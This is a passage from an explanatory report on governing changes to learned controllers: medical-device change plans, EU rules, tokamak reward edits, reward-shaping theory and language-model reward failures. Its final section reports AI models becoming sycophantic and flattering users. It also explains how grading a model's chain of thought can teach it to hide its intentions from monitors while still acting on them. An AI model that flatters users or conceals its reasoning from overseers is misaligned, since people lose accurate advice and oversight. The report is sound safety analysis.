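| Control-IQ+ | May 2025 | None in the database entry |
| DBLG2 | December 2025 | None in the company's summary |
| SmartGuard | July 2026 | Integration with future connected devices |

The two plans with a published description concern connected equipment, and neither description mentions retraining a dosing algorithm or changing its objective. Neither plan cites the guidance for AI software. CamDiab followed guidance on devices that work together, and Medtronic followed a 2024 draft on change control plans for medical devices in general. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* describes that draft as extending such plans to devices without AI.

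A new pump can still change the safety envelope. If it took 60 minutes to return to its preset rate instead of 30, the earlier calculation would give two extra units of insulin and a fall in glucose of 100 mg/dL. Under CamDiab's plan, the company may distribute the app with a new pump only once the combination meets acceptance criteria for software, security, communication between devices, human factors, labelling and training. The public summary does not include the criteria, so outsiders cannot check whether they cover how long the pump takes to return to its preset rate.

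Medtronic's documents show that the company had to obtain one clearance to use SmartGuard for type 2 diabetes and another to use it with two additional brands of insulin. Both changes could affect how the same dose acts in the body.

There is little public evidence of how often companies use their plans. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency authorised a plan for Tandem's Control-IQ+ but does not list changes made under it. Tandem needed another clearance for Control-IQ+ in April 2026, and FDA records show no plan authorised with that clearance. The entry does not indicate why Tandem made the new submission or whether the earlier plan covers the newer version.

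DBLG2 has a self-learning module that uses each person's history to adjust the app's settings for meals, corrections and basal insulin. Two users with the same app may therefore have different controllers after a few months, although neither the company nor the FDA has approved a new version. This can be safe if the learning rule is fixed and keeps every setting within tested limits. The tests have to cover the settings the rule could reach as well as the initial ones.

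### Foreseen changes in EU law

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply, a requirement that resembles the FDA's modification protocol.

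An independent assessment body would normally check the plan for an insulin controller that counts as high-risk AI. For some other systems, including AI safety components in gas and electricity supply, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it can decide which future changes count as foreseen without anyone else's approval. Boeing's description of MCAS as a small addition to an existing system is a good argument against letting providers make that decision alone.

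The Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is mainly relevant to industrial machines such as robots. For systems with "self-evolving behaviour", it instead limits what the machine may do: whatever the control system learns, it must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Software that performs safety functions must allow data on its safety decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year.

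The AI Act's exception depends on how the software changes, while these machinery rules limit what the machine may do after any change. A robot needs both kinds of rule. A limit on its movement space works for any policy, but a policy could still swing the arm dangerously fast within that space. The movement limit is also harder to apply to a process controller, which might cause an explosion by moving only a valve. For such a controller, the "defined task" would have to include limits on pressure, temperature and rate of change.

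### Changes that nobody foresaw

These plans cover only changes the manufacturer can predict, but the most urgent changes often follow a surprise. The FDA's summary for CamAPS FX describes the planned changes as "foreseen at the time of the submission". Suppose many users start taking a weight-loss drug that slows digestion. Insulin for a meal may then act before the glucose from the food arrives, causing users' glucose to drop after eating. If the plan covers only new pumps, a correction to the dosing algorithm would probably need its own submission, and users could be at risk while they wait.

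One argument for outside review is that unforeseen changes need it most, because nobody has yet worked out their effects and an urgent correction can introduce a new fault. Approving routine updates in advance also leaves regulators more time to review unforeseen ones. During the review, the manufacturer can warn users or advise them to turn off automatic dosing.

A company can also revise its plan. Medtronic's June 2026 submission included an updated plan, and nearly every other item in its comparison with the previous version was unchanged. The FDA cleared the submission in 28 days, compared with about eight months for DBLG2, a new product. Two cases cannot establish how long reviews usually take, but they suggest that revising a plan can take less time than a first clearance.

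This reply is convincing for changes outside a plan but less so for changes inside one, because a company may foresee a change without foreseeing its effects. Boeing, for instance, knew it was increasing MCAS's authority but did not trace how the increase affected its assumptions about pilots.

Approved changes can also add up. Suppose a protocol allows each retrained version to increase users' time below 70 mg/dL by up to 0.2 percentage points over the previous one. After ten updates, users could spend 4% of the day below that level instead of 2%, or 58 minutes instead of 29, even though every update passed its test. The protocol should therefore compare each new version with the one the FDA originally cleared.

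## Revising and comparing reward functions: the TCV tokamak controller

Halving one weight in an insulin algorithm's two-term objective can change a patient's treatment while every dose limit stays the same. In a reward with a dozen terms, an engineer who edits one cannot easily predict how the retrained controller will behave. Researchers at TCV, a Swiss fusion device, have published several such edits, with results from both the simulator and the real machine.

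TCV (Tokamak à Configuration Variable) is a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that holds a plasma with magnetic fields. A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Physicists use TCV to study plasmas of different shapes. Tall, narrow plasmas keep their heat better, but a small drift up or down grows within milliseconds unless the magnetic coils correct it. If control fails, the plasma can collapse suddenly in a disruption, which can damage some machines.

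### One network for 19 coils

Conventional control uses separate loops for the plasma's current, position and shape, and engineers must redo much of the design for each new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these loops with one neural network. Every tenth of a millisecond, the network read 92 magnetic measurements and the targets for that moment, and sent a voltage command to each of 19 coils. It had 50 microseconds to compute these commands.

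The team trained the network in a simulator, usually for one to three days with 5,000 copies running in parallel, and then used it on TCV without further tuning. In the first full demonstration, the typical error was 0.75 cm in the plasma's shape and 0.62 kA in its current, below the 2 cm and 5 kA the team had considered reasonable. Other networks, trained with slightly different rewards, produced more unusual shapes and held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

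### Building the reward from scaled errors

*Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022) lists 18 components from which engineers could build a reward, such as the plasma's current, its height divided by its width, and the distance of its edge from target points. For each component, the software computes the difference between the actual and desired values and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. It then combines the scores into one number, scaled so that a perfect second of control earns 100 points.

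Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, describe the conversion with two settings, *good* and *bad*. An error of *x* earns

score = 2 / (1 + 19<sup>(*x* − good)/(bad − good)</sup>), up to a maximum of 1.

The score is therefore 1 at *good* and 0.1 at *bad*. The original reward for shape had *good* at 0.5 cm and *bad* at 5 cm, so a controller gained no further reward by reducing an error below 0.5 cm.

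To combine scores *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on with weights *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the software can use

total = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>e<sup>α*x*<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>e<sup>α*x*<sub>i</sub></sup>.

A negative α gives low scores more influence, so a controller cannot make up for a badly wrong shape with a perfect current. With two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and α = −5, the total is 0.548, below the plain average of 0.7.

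The formula can also lower the total when one score improves. If the better score rises from 0.9 to 1.0, the total falls to 0.538, because the perfect score has even less influence. In this case the reward slightly favours a controller that does worse on the quantity it already controls well. A reviewer could easily miss this when reading the formula, but would find it by trying a few values.

Felici said that finding a reward that worked took some trial and error. Some of the terms correct behaviour that earlier rewards had allowed. In early experiments, the network sometimes drove the plasma's current with different coils from the ones engineers normally use, which put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. The team then added a term that kept the currents in the two usual coils close together. Degrave and colleagues also added a term that discouraged coil currents near zero,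 where the power supplies could get stuck. Both terms reflect what engineers learned about the machine, so deleting one later to simplify the reward could bring the old problem back.

### Limits in training and protection on the machine

A training run ended early, with a large negative reward, if the simulated plasma reached a forbidden state. Felici gives three examples: a current exceeded its limit, the plasma was too far from its target, or the simulator failed to find a solution. The team also ended runs in conditions the simulator was known to represent poorly, so the network learned to avoid them.

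These limits influenced the network during training, but none of them acted as a guard during an experiment. The software did not compute the reward during an experiment, and the network could in principle command a state that would have ended a training run. A conventional controller created the plasma and handed control to the network at a preset time. The published account does not describe a guard that would have taken control back if the network had failed.

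Degrave and colleagues state that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. They advise adding a simpler fallback controller or an interlock on any tokamak that cannot tolerate certain kinds of disruption. Control failures matter less on TCV, which holds a plasma for at most three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset (Google DeepMind, 2022). A power plant that had to run for months would need such a fallback or interlock.

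### A tighter reward helped in simulation but not always on TCV

Tracey and colleagues tightened the shape score by moving *good* from 0.5 cm to 0 and *bad* from 5 cm to 2.5 cm. In a simple task of holding a plasma steady, the average simulated error fell from 0.57 cm to 0.20 cm. The old reward already gave full marks at an error of 0.5 cm, so the controller probably stopped improving near that point because little more reward was available.

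The team then ran one experiment on TCV with each controller.

| Controller | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| New training software, old reward | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| New training software, tighter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The tighter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it by almost a quarter on the tokamak. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range covered in training, and that the more precise controller may have performed worse under that condition. Each controller was tested in only one experiment, so chance could also explain the difference. Either way, the simulator result alone did not justify installing the new version.

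A harder task was the "snowflake", a shape with two X-points close together. An X-point is a place where the magnetic boundary of the plasma crosses itself and exhaust can leave. Here the researchers compared four ways of training in simulation:

| Training | Average X-point error |
|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.67 cm |
| Original reward, trained for longer | 0.54 cm |
| Original reward, then a tighter one | 0.29 cm |
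| Tighter reward from the start | 1.20 cm |

The last two controllers finished training on the same reward, yet one was about four times as accurate as the other. The tight reward gave almost no points for a nearly correct snowflake, so a network trained on it from the start usually failed to find the shape at all. To explain the difference, a change record would need to include the final reward, the earlier rewards in order, and the policy that training started from.

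On TCV, the controller trained in two stages had an X-point error of 1.74 cm, compared with 3.66 cm in the 2022 experiment. This is a 52% reduction, although the paper's text gives 59.7%, and the newer training software may account for part of it. The plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. The error covers only the time before control was lost, so a reviewer who compared only the two errors would have approved the new controller without learning that it had lost the plasma. TCV evidently tolerated the disruption, since the paper includes later-numbered experiments.

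Tracey and colleagues also cut the training time for one complex task from 40 hours to about 10. They did this by dividing the experiment into shorter parts and using groups of simulators to train on each part from the beginning, not by changing the reward.

### Controllers that take targets as inputs

The TCV team trained a separate policy for each experiment. Some newer controllers can follow new targets without retraining, which reduces the number of reward changes. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applied the TCV approach to DIII-D, a larger American tokamak. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, then trained a controller for the same machine on 120 shapes, with a new random target every quarter of a second. In simulation, its average error on a new fixed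 shape was 2.01 cm. On the real device, the researchers showed only qualitatively that it could follow a changing shape.

Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained one controller for many ways of starting a plasma in the Chinese tokamak EAST, so far only in simulation. The plasma starts out touching the inner wall and must detach from it, so the researchers added a bonus of one point for every step after it detached. As they had expected, other targets mattered less around the transition. In almost every version, the controller stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified. The researchers think this may have made the transition smoother and more stable, which is plausible, but the written targets no longer fully described what the controller would do.

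They also tested 1,024 combinations of targets. The plasma detached at least once in every test with a target current between 200 and 250 kA, but in only 59% of those between 300 and 350 kA. Operators can use such results to see which targets are safe to request. Detaching once is a weak test, though, and the plasma was still detached at the end of the run in only 73% of the tests in the lower range and 28% of those in the higher range.

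Other researchers have given learned software less direct control. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to plan the plasma shutdown in advance. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026), a neural network proposes coil currents, which conventional controllers then try to achieve. The second arrangement leaves room for machine protection between the network and the coils, much as local controllers stand between a learned controller and the machines in a cooling plant.

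### Edits that leave the best policy unchanged

Some reward edits are harmless in theory. Suppose that at step *t* the plant moves from state *s*<sub>*t*</sub> to *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> and the controller earns *r*<sub>*t*</sub>. Training aims to maximise the expected value of

*r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>2</sub> + …,

where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If an engineer doubles every reward, the total for every policy doubles and the best policy stays the best. The same is true for any positive factor.

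The factor must apply to the whole reward, including the penalty for ending a run early. If the engineer doubles the scores for shape and current but not the penalty, the penalty counts for half as much relative to them, and a riskier policy may then earn the highest reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, identified a second kind of harmless edit. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add

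γΦ(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

to the reward at each step. Over the first two steps, the additions come to γΦ(*s*<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) + γ[γΦ(*s*<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>1</sub>)]. The two terms with *s*<sub>1</sub> cancel, and the same happens at every later step. After *T* steps, what remains is

γ<sup>*T*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>).

If the potential is bounded, the first term approaches zero as *T* grows. If the run can end, the potential of the final state must be zero. Every policy that starts in *s*<sub>0</sub> then loses the same amount, Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), so the ranking of policies does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward would change the best policy in some plant, though not necessarily in the one at hand.

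Engineers use such additions to speed up training. Suppose they want the controller of the invented tank to bring the level into a target band. If they add a point each time the level enters the band, the controller can collect points by moving the level in and out. If they instead use a potential of 1 inside the band and 0 outside, with γ = 0.99, the controller gains 0.99 when the level enters and loses 1 when it leaves. If the level leaves one step after entering, the discounted loss is also 0.99, so the cycle gains nothing. The EAST bonus lacks this form, because the controller kept earning it for as long as the plasma stayed detached.

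Tightening *good* and *bad* can also change which controller scores higher. Tracey and colleagues argue that in theory many settings should be roughly equivalent, since a smaller error never earns a lower score. That may be true for many tasks, but not necessarily when scores are added up over time. Suppose one controller always has an error of 1 cm, and another spends half its time at 0 and half at 2 cm. By the formula above, the steady controller averages 0.84 on the original shape score and the wobbling one averages 0.77. On the tighter score they average 0.47 and 0.59, so the wobbling controller ranks higher.

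Even a harmless edit guarantees only that the best policy stays the same. Training may still produce a different policy, because the edit changes how quickly the network learns and which policies training explores. An engineer can therefore use the theorem to show that the objective has not changed, but should still test the new policy.

### A penalty of 5 or 3 points per trip

A small edit to the reward function can change which policy is best. In a hypothetical plant, policy A produces 100 units a day with no trips, while policy B produces 112 but runs closer to a limit, and the guard trips three times a day. The reward is the number of units minus a penalty for each trip.

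| Penalty per trip | Policy A | Policy B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 52 | A |
| 5 | 100 | 97 | A |
| 3 | 100 | 103 | B |

The two policies tie at a penalty of 4. Lowering the penalty from 20 to 5 therefore does not change which one is chosen, while lowering it from 4.1 to 3.9 takes the plant from no trips to three a day. As with the weight on energy use in the cooling plant, doubling the value of a unit has the same effect as lowering the penalty. With the penalty still at 5, A then scores 200 and B scores 209.

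*Optimizing Production Planning and Control* (Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues, 2025) recommends changing one element of a reward at a time and documenting the result. It covers factory scheduling, but the advice would help here, because an engineer who changed both numbers at once could not tell which had caused the trips. Testing each change separately can still miss their combined effect. A stays ahead if the engineer only raises the value of a unit to 1.2 points (120 to 119.4) or only lowers the penalty to 4.5 (100 to 98.5), but B wins by 120.9 to 120 if the engineer makes both changes.

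### Can a distance between rewards replace a test?

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure called EPIC, which estimates how much a reward has changed without training a new policy. EPIC adjusts both rewards to remove the effect of any potential, then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a chosen sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by scaling and a potential, and 1 for exact opposites.

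The answer depends on the sample, which may contain steps that the plant could never take. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) uses an approximate model of the plant to keep the comparison closer to realistic steps. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) identifies further problems with earlier measures and proposes a new family of measures. A STARC distance removes differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies in the given plant, scales both rewards to the same size, and measures the remaining difference. The paper proves that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss that could result from choosing policies by the wrong reward.

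A worst case can differ a lot from what happens in a particular plant. A simplified version of such a distance treats each reward in the example as an arrow with two components, the value of a unit and the penalty for a trip. A penalty of 5 gives (1, −5) and a penalty of 3 gives (1, −3). After both arrows are shortened to length 1, their tips are 0.12 apart. The tips for penalties of 5 and 20 are 0.15 apart. Measuring output in other units changes these distances but not which one is larger.

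So the distance is larger for the edit that changes nothing than for the one that causes three trips a day. A plant that required a review only for distances above 0.13 would review the first edit and miss the second. A distance of zero is useful because it shows that an edit is harmless in theory, but a small positive distance is much weaker evidence when two policies have nearly equal scores, as they often will after long training.

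Newer work on rewards learned from data supports the same conclusion. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proved that a learned reward can have a small average error on its test data and still lead to a bad policy, because the new policy may spend its time in situations that were rare in those data.

The alternative is to train policies with each reward and compare their behavior. Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026) did this for a simulated penicillin reactor in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*. They used a hand-written reward, one learned from 2,133 comparisons between pairs of short recordings, and a combination of the two. They first drew maps of each reward, which was feasible because the rewards had only six inputs. The maps showed that the hand-written reward did not account for excess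 nutrients, which slow the microbes' growth.

They then trained 25 controllers with each reward and tested the best three for each reward from 100 starting conditions. None of these nine broke the limit on microbe concentration, while the controller that training started from broke it three times. The average scores for the best controller from each reward were 107, 109 and 110, with a standard deviation of about 20 across starting conditions, so the rewards are hard to rank. Testing only the best three of 25 also doesn't show how often training goes wrong, which matters for a plant that will be retraining its controller regularly.

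### How the edit affects the fallback

Suppose the invented plant's fallback fails once in 1,000 demands. Policy B trips three times a day, or 1,095 times a year, so the expected number of failures is

1,095 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1 per year.

The safety envelope, trip settings and fallback are unchanged. If the original safety analysis assumed one trip a month, its expected failure rate was 0.012 a year, or one failure in about 83 years. Returning to that rate under policy B would require a fallback about 90 times more reliable. A guard whose guarantee holds for any controller does not prevent this increase in failures unless its design risk already allows for that many demands.

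The multiplication assumes that every demand has the same independent chance of failure. That suits a valve that sometimes sticks as it starts to move, but it overstates the danger from hidden faults that develop between tests, because frequent trips reveal them sooner. The chemical plant's shut-off system, for example, would develop such a fault about 0.015 times a year. With three trips a day, each fault would cause one failure within hours before someone repaired it, so these faults would cause about 0.015 failures a year. But the extra trips would also wear out the valve, so the fault rate might rise.

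The same numbers can help to choose the penalty. If a failure of the fallback loses the equivalent of *C* units of production, each trip has an expected loss of *C*/1,000, plus any production the trip interrupts. Policy B gains 12 units for three trips, or 4 per trip, so it is not worth the risk once *C* exceeds 4,000 units, which is 40 days of production under policy A. A penalty of 3 would be too low for almost any failure that destroys equipment.

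The right penalty also depends on how reliable the fallback is. If engineers find that the fallback fails once in 500 demands, twice the assumed rate, the expected loss from each trip doubles, and they should revise the reward along with the safety analysis. For failures that could injure people, a fixed maximum demand rate is better than a penalty, since no amount of extra production should justify more trips.

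### Who may change the weights?

appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a process-control project in which operators can adjust the reward function "on the fly", even after training. This would not work on TCV, where the finished network does not use the reward. The ProcessRLC controller includes a learned model of the plant, so it can probably use that model to score possible commands with the current reward function. The project reports that control error was 60% lower and that manual control fell from 20 days to less than one, but it does not name the plant or give the period.

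There are good reasons to give operators this freedom. They know about conditions that the reward leaves out, such as a sudden rise in the price of steam or a pump that has started vibrating, and a week-long approval would come too late. They already change setpoints during a shift. If they cannot adjust the controller, they may switch it off, and the plant would lose any benefit it brought. If an independent guard enforces the limits, a badly chosen weight should reduce production without making the plant unsafe.

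That last argument fails if the new weight increases the demand rate. An operator who lowers the invented plant's penalty to 3 sees output rise by 12% the same day, but doesn't see the extra risk until the fallback fails. Policy B has a 91% chance of running for its first 30 days without a failure, so early experience would probably make the change look good. A reviewer who had to approve the edit could first ask for the expected number of trips.

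Requiring approval for every change would slow engineers down. Felici's account of trial and error suggests that they need to try many rewards before they find a good one, and reviewing every attempt made in a simulator would not protect anyone. Reviewers who see dozens of trivial edits may also stop reading carefully and miss an important change.

As with the weight in the insulin algorithm, the best arrangement is probably to approve a range in advance, within which operators may choose freely. For a simple reward like the invented one, it is easy to find the riskiest point in such a range. Suppose X is the best policy at a penalty of *p*, and Y is the best at a lower penalty *q*. Then

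units(X) − *p* × trips(X) ≥ units(Y) − *p* × trips(Y),

units(Y) − *q* × trips(Y) ≥ units(X) − *q* × trips(X).

Adding the two lines and cancelling the units gives (*p* − *q*) × (trips(Y) − trips(X)) ≥ 0. Lowering the penalty therefore never makes the best policy trip less often, and the highest demand rate occurs at the lowest penalty allowed. If engineers test that setting and the fallback can handle the resulting trips, the rest of the range should be acceptable too.

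This reasoning assumes that the reward adds its terms and that the software finds the best policy or one close to it. The TCV reward combines its scores in a more complicated way, so its engineers would have to test points throughout the range. Even when the reward only adds its terms, the learned model of the plant may be wrong. The control system should therefore record each new weight with the time and the operator's name, count the trips, and restore the last approved weights when the count reaches the number the safety analysis allowed. If that number were 12 a year, policy B would reach it on the fourth day.

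## Reward changes in language-model training and the records they call for

A chat model controls no physical equipment, so the trip counter that protects the invented plant would not work for it. Its developers still change its reward function often, and a bad change can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. OpenAI has explained three of its reward failures in more detail than most owners of learned plant controllers have explained theirs.

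OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains these models. Engineers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text and fine-tune it on good example answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, software scores each one with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Some scores come from graders, which are language models that read and rate transcripts.

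The reward function therefore includes the grader and its inputs as well as the weighted formula. An engineer who replaces a grader with a newer model, rewrites its instructions or gives it more text to read has changed the reward, even if the formula's weights stay the same.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

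The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy.

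Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In a hypothetical example, the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.10 points above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the difference by 0.04 towards the flattering answer. The candid answer still leads by 0.06 with any one change and by 0.02 with any two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.02. Each change would pass a separate test that recorded only which answer scored higher, whereas recording the size of the lead would show that the first change had reduced it by 40%.

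OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem for different reasons. Its offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

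The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new signal had just trained the model to improve. A chemical plant that uses one simulator both to train its policy and to calculate its trip settings has the same weakness.

Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good metrics, and it launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

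The company was watching early use, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so it was fully back in place about five days after the rollout began. There was no automatic trigger for the restoration, so people had to decide to do it.

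Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, planned an early test phase for volunteers and promised fuller release notes. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected subtle effects, and it concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared the longer one to a good postmortem of an outage.

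These commitments apply to the launch of a finished model. They do not require anyone to approve a new reward signal before training starts, when the signal is easiest to remove.

### Goblins

The second failure was mostly harmless, and it illustrates how far a reward's effects can spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had started mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors.

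In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the search. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

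ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one called Nerdy was instructed to use language playfully. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other answers did. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

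That signal applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions rose during training in answers with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. OpenAI thinks a second process then reinforced the habit. Engineers reuse some of a model's outputs as example answers for later training, so a tic that once received a high reward can become an example to imitate.

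No evaluation score fell and no training metric jumped, so none of the usual tests pointed to a particular change. OpenAI relied on complaints from users and employees, and on a researcher who had happened to notice the word.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. Its example answers contained many goblins and gremlins, and further searches found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction in Codex, its coding agent, telling the model not to mention them.

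Removing a reward does not undo its effects if the model's outputs are already in its successor's training data. The same could happen in a plant that trains its model on the learned controller's records, as the team in the building trials eventually did.

### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers and monitoring software read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that does not.

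Rewarding the reasoning can destroy this advantage. If a grader gives a low score whenever it finds a bad intention in the reasoning, the model can raise its score by no longer writing such intentions down, even if it still acts on them. Developers therefore try to keep graders from seeing the reasoning.

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had read the models' reasoning by mistake during the training of several recent models. Nobody had decided to change the reward. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of trajectories (recorded attempts at a task) for one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

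No check caught the error before the models were in use. OpenAI found it when it built a system to detect this kind of mistake automatically and scanned its past training runs. The same scan can now warn engineers about such mistakes in new runs.

Anthropic, a rival developer, made a similar mistake on a larger scale, exposing reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding such training. Outsiders evidently could not tell that it had happened at OpenAI, and neither could OpenAI's own staff before the scan.

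### Redwood's review of the evidence

OpenAI investigated whether the mistake had made its models harder to monitor and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, reviewed a draft of OpenAI's account and mostly agreed.

OpenAI had two main lines of evidence. First, graders that could read the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. Second, a score for how well the models' reasoning could be monitored stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

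Redwood estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects too small for these comparisons to detect. Suppose that the model writes that it wants to gain power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and that the grader lowers the score only in those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, where 1.5% of trajectories were affected, that is 15 trajectories in a million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) If two ordinary graders disagree 3% of the time, nobody would notice an extra disagreement of 0.1%.

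Over a very long training run, even this weak pressure might teach the model to stop writing such statements. Redwood estimates a probability of perhaps 3% that the mistake suppressed these or similarly worrying statements. If it did, OpenAI would have lost evidence about the model's aims, though the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out.

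OpenAI had also deliberately trained on reasoning in experiments and seen little change in the properties it measured. All but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but pointed out that others, such as rare remarks about bad goals, might change faster. Knowing the total amount of training would help settle the matter, but OpenAI keeps it secret for commercial reasons.

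Redwood judged that OpenAI's account looks very reasonable to someone who gives the company the benefit of the doubt, but would not convince someone who suspects selective reporting. The review improved the account, because OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. Redwood also proposed a simple measurement that would have helped: the average difference between the scores with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

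### Safety cases before training continues

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as deploy, and counted training and fine-tuning as development.

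OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI moved towards this position after several incidents involving its own agents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

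Several of the guidelines concern the reward. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants people and AI agents to review training datasets, and graders to penalise models that exploit flaws in a test environment. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning. The company also recommends storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, and using a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically. The GPT-4o rollout lacked an automatic trip like this, which can act without waiting for people to meet.

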